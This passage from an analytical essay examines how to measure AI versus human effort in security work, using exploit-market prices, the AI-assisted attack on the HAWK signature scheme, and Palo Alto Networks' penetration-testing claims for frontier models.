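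Part of the gap exists because a bounty usually pays for information about a flaw, while governments buy reliable exploits. The rest depends on how much the buyer wants access to a particular product and how few people can supply it. Ablon and Bogart conclude that labour accounts for less than half the price of an exploit. One person in the trade told them that exploits for the Tor anonymity browser sold for about a hundred times what bounty programmes paid for flaws in Firefox. Sellers also exaggerate their prices in public to raise market prices.

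If an AI finds a flaw for $1,000 and the exploit sells for $100,000, its owner makes a large profit, but we can't conclude that a person would have needed 100 times as much effort. If AI made such exploits common, their price would fall, even though people would still need as many hours to write one.

Bounties can also understate effort. An average reward of $650 wouldn't pay for one day at RAND's rate. Suppose 40 hunters each spend ten hours on a program and one of them earns $650. The company gets 400 hours of work for $650 because the other 39 hunters go unpaid. An AI search that finds the same flaw for $1,000 costs the company more, but probably uses far fewer resources overall.

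### Sixty hours against two years

HAWK is a proposed standard for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message comes from its supposed sender. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), an international team that included Leiden researchers designed it to withstand future quantum computers. By July 2026, HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review that the US standards agency NIST ran over two years.

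That month, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Mythos Preview and one researcher found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 in model fees. HAWK was not yet in use. Because people chose the target beforehand, the case provides little evidence about broad search, but it is a good test of the three measures.

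The two years are the length of HAWK's review period. During that time experts could look at HAWK when they chose, and they also had competing proposals to examine and other jobs to do. Counting all of the roughly 17,500 hours in two years as human effort would make the AI almost 300 times faster. Neither Anthropic nor Leiden University says how many hours experts actually spent on HAWK. The total would be 1,600 hours if 20 experts spent 80 hours each, or 120 hours if three spent 40 each.

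Several agents worked in parallel, so the 60 hours don't measure working time either. The agents also began by reading extensively in published research, which had already established that one kind of discovery would make an attack possible. According to Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the attack extended well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The AI's result therefore relied partly on earlier human work, which would have helped a human attacker just as much.

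Cost is a somewhat better basis for comparison. At RAND's daily rate, $100,000 would pay a specialist for about 124 working days, or nearly half a year. A fair test would have been to hire someone to spend that time only on breaking HAWK. The specialist might have succeeded in a month or found nothing, and we can't tell which from the two-year review. The review does show that the existing process had missed a serious weakness, and that adding an AI search to it was worthwhile.

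The $100,000 may also leave out some of the cost of unsuccessful attempts. Anthropic presented its two strongest attacks and weaker results on several other ciphers, but gave no total for everything it tried. The time to a discovery can also be misleading. The model took a week to find the other main attack, on a deliberately weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

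### A year's testing in under three weeks

The security company Palo Alto Networks was among the first to use Mythos Preview. In April, its chief product officer wrote in *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (Klarich, 2026) that the newest models had done "the equivalent of a full year's worth of penetration testing effort" in less than three weeks. The same post introduced a service based on these models.

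Palo Alto Networks' claim changed as the company repeated it. Its May product announcement, *A New Era of Security* (2026), says three weeks of work with the models "matched a full year of manual penetration testing, with broader coverage". After a later press briefing, Cybersecurity Dive reported that testers who had spent months in Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes had found as many flaws as they would normally find in a year. These statements are not equivalent, because a year's effort, a year's results and a year's number of flaws are different measures.

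None of these accounts states how many people the year of testing involved, which products they tested, or how many flaws they found. Epoch AI listed the claim among its evidence on Mythos Preview in June but added none of these details.

Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the company scanned more than 130 products in about a month and found 75 real flaws, compared with the usual five to ten a month. At the usual rate, finding 75 would take between seven and a half and 15 months, so "a year" is plausible as a count. The increase is large, but it also reflects a month of unusually intensive searching, and the count doesn't measure how hard the flaws were to find. *Palo Alto Defenders Guide Refutes Mythos Claim*, from the critical blog flyingpenguin, argues that commercial code scanners have produced similar findings for over twenty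 years.

The saving in human work is much less certain. Klarich wrote that hundreds of the company's best engineers had been assessing the models and learning to use them. If 200 engineers had done this full time for three weeks, they would have put in more than 11 years of work, over twice what a team of five would put in during a year of testing. Klarich also told Axios that the company had spent a tremendous amount of time building the system that connects the models to its products, and that about 30% of the models' reports were false.

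Digital Today, citing The Information, reports that Palo Alto Networks quickly used about $1 million worth of tokens, which Anthropic's subsidies covered. At RAND's rate, $1 million pays for nearly five years of an exploit developer's time. If the tokens were used in the same three weeks of testing, the models cost more than a year of one person's work but less than a year of a six-person team's, not counting the engineers' time.
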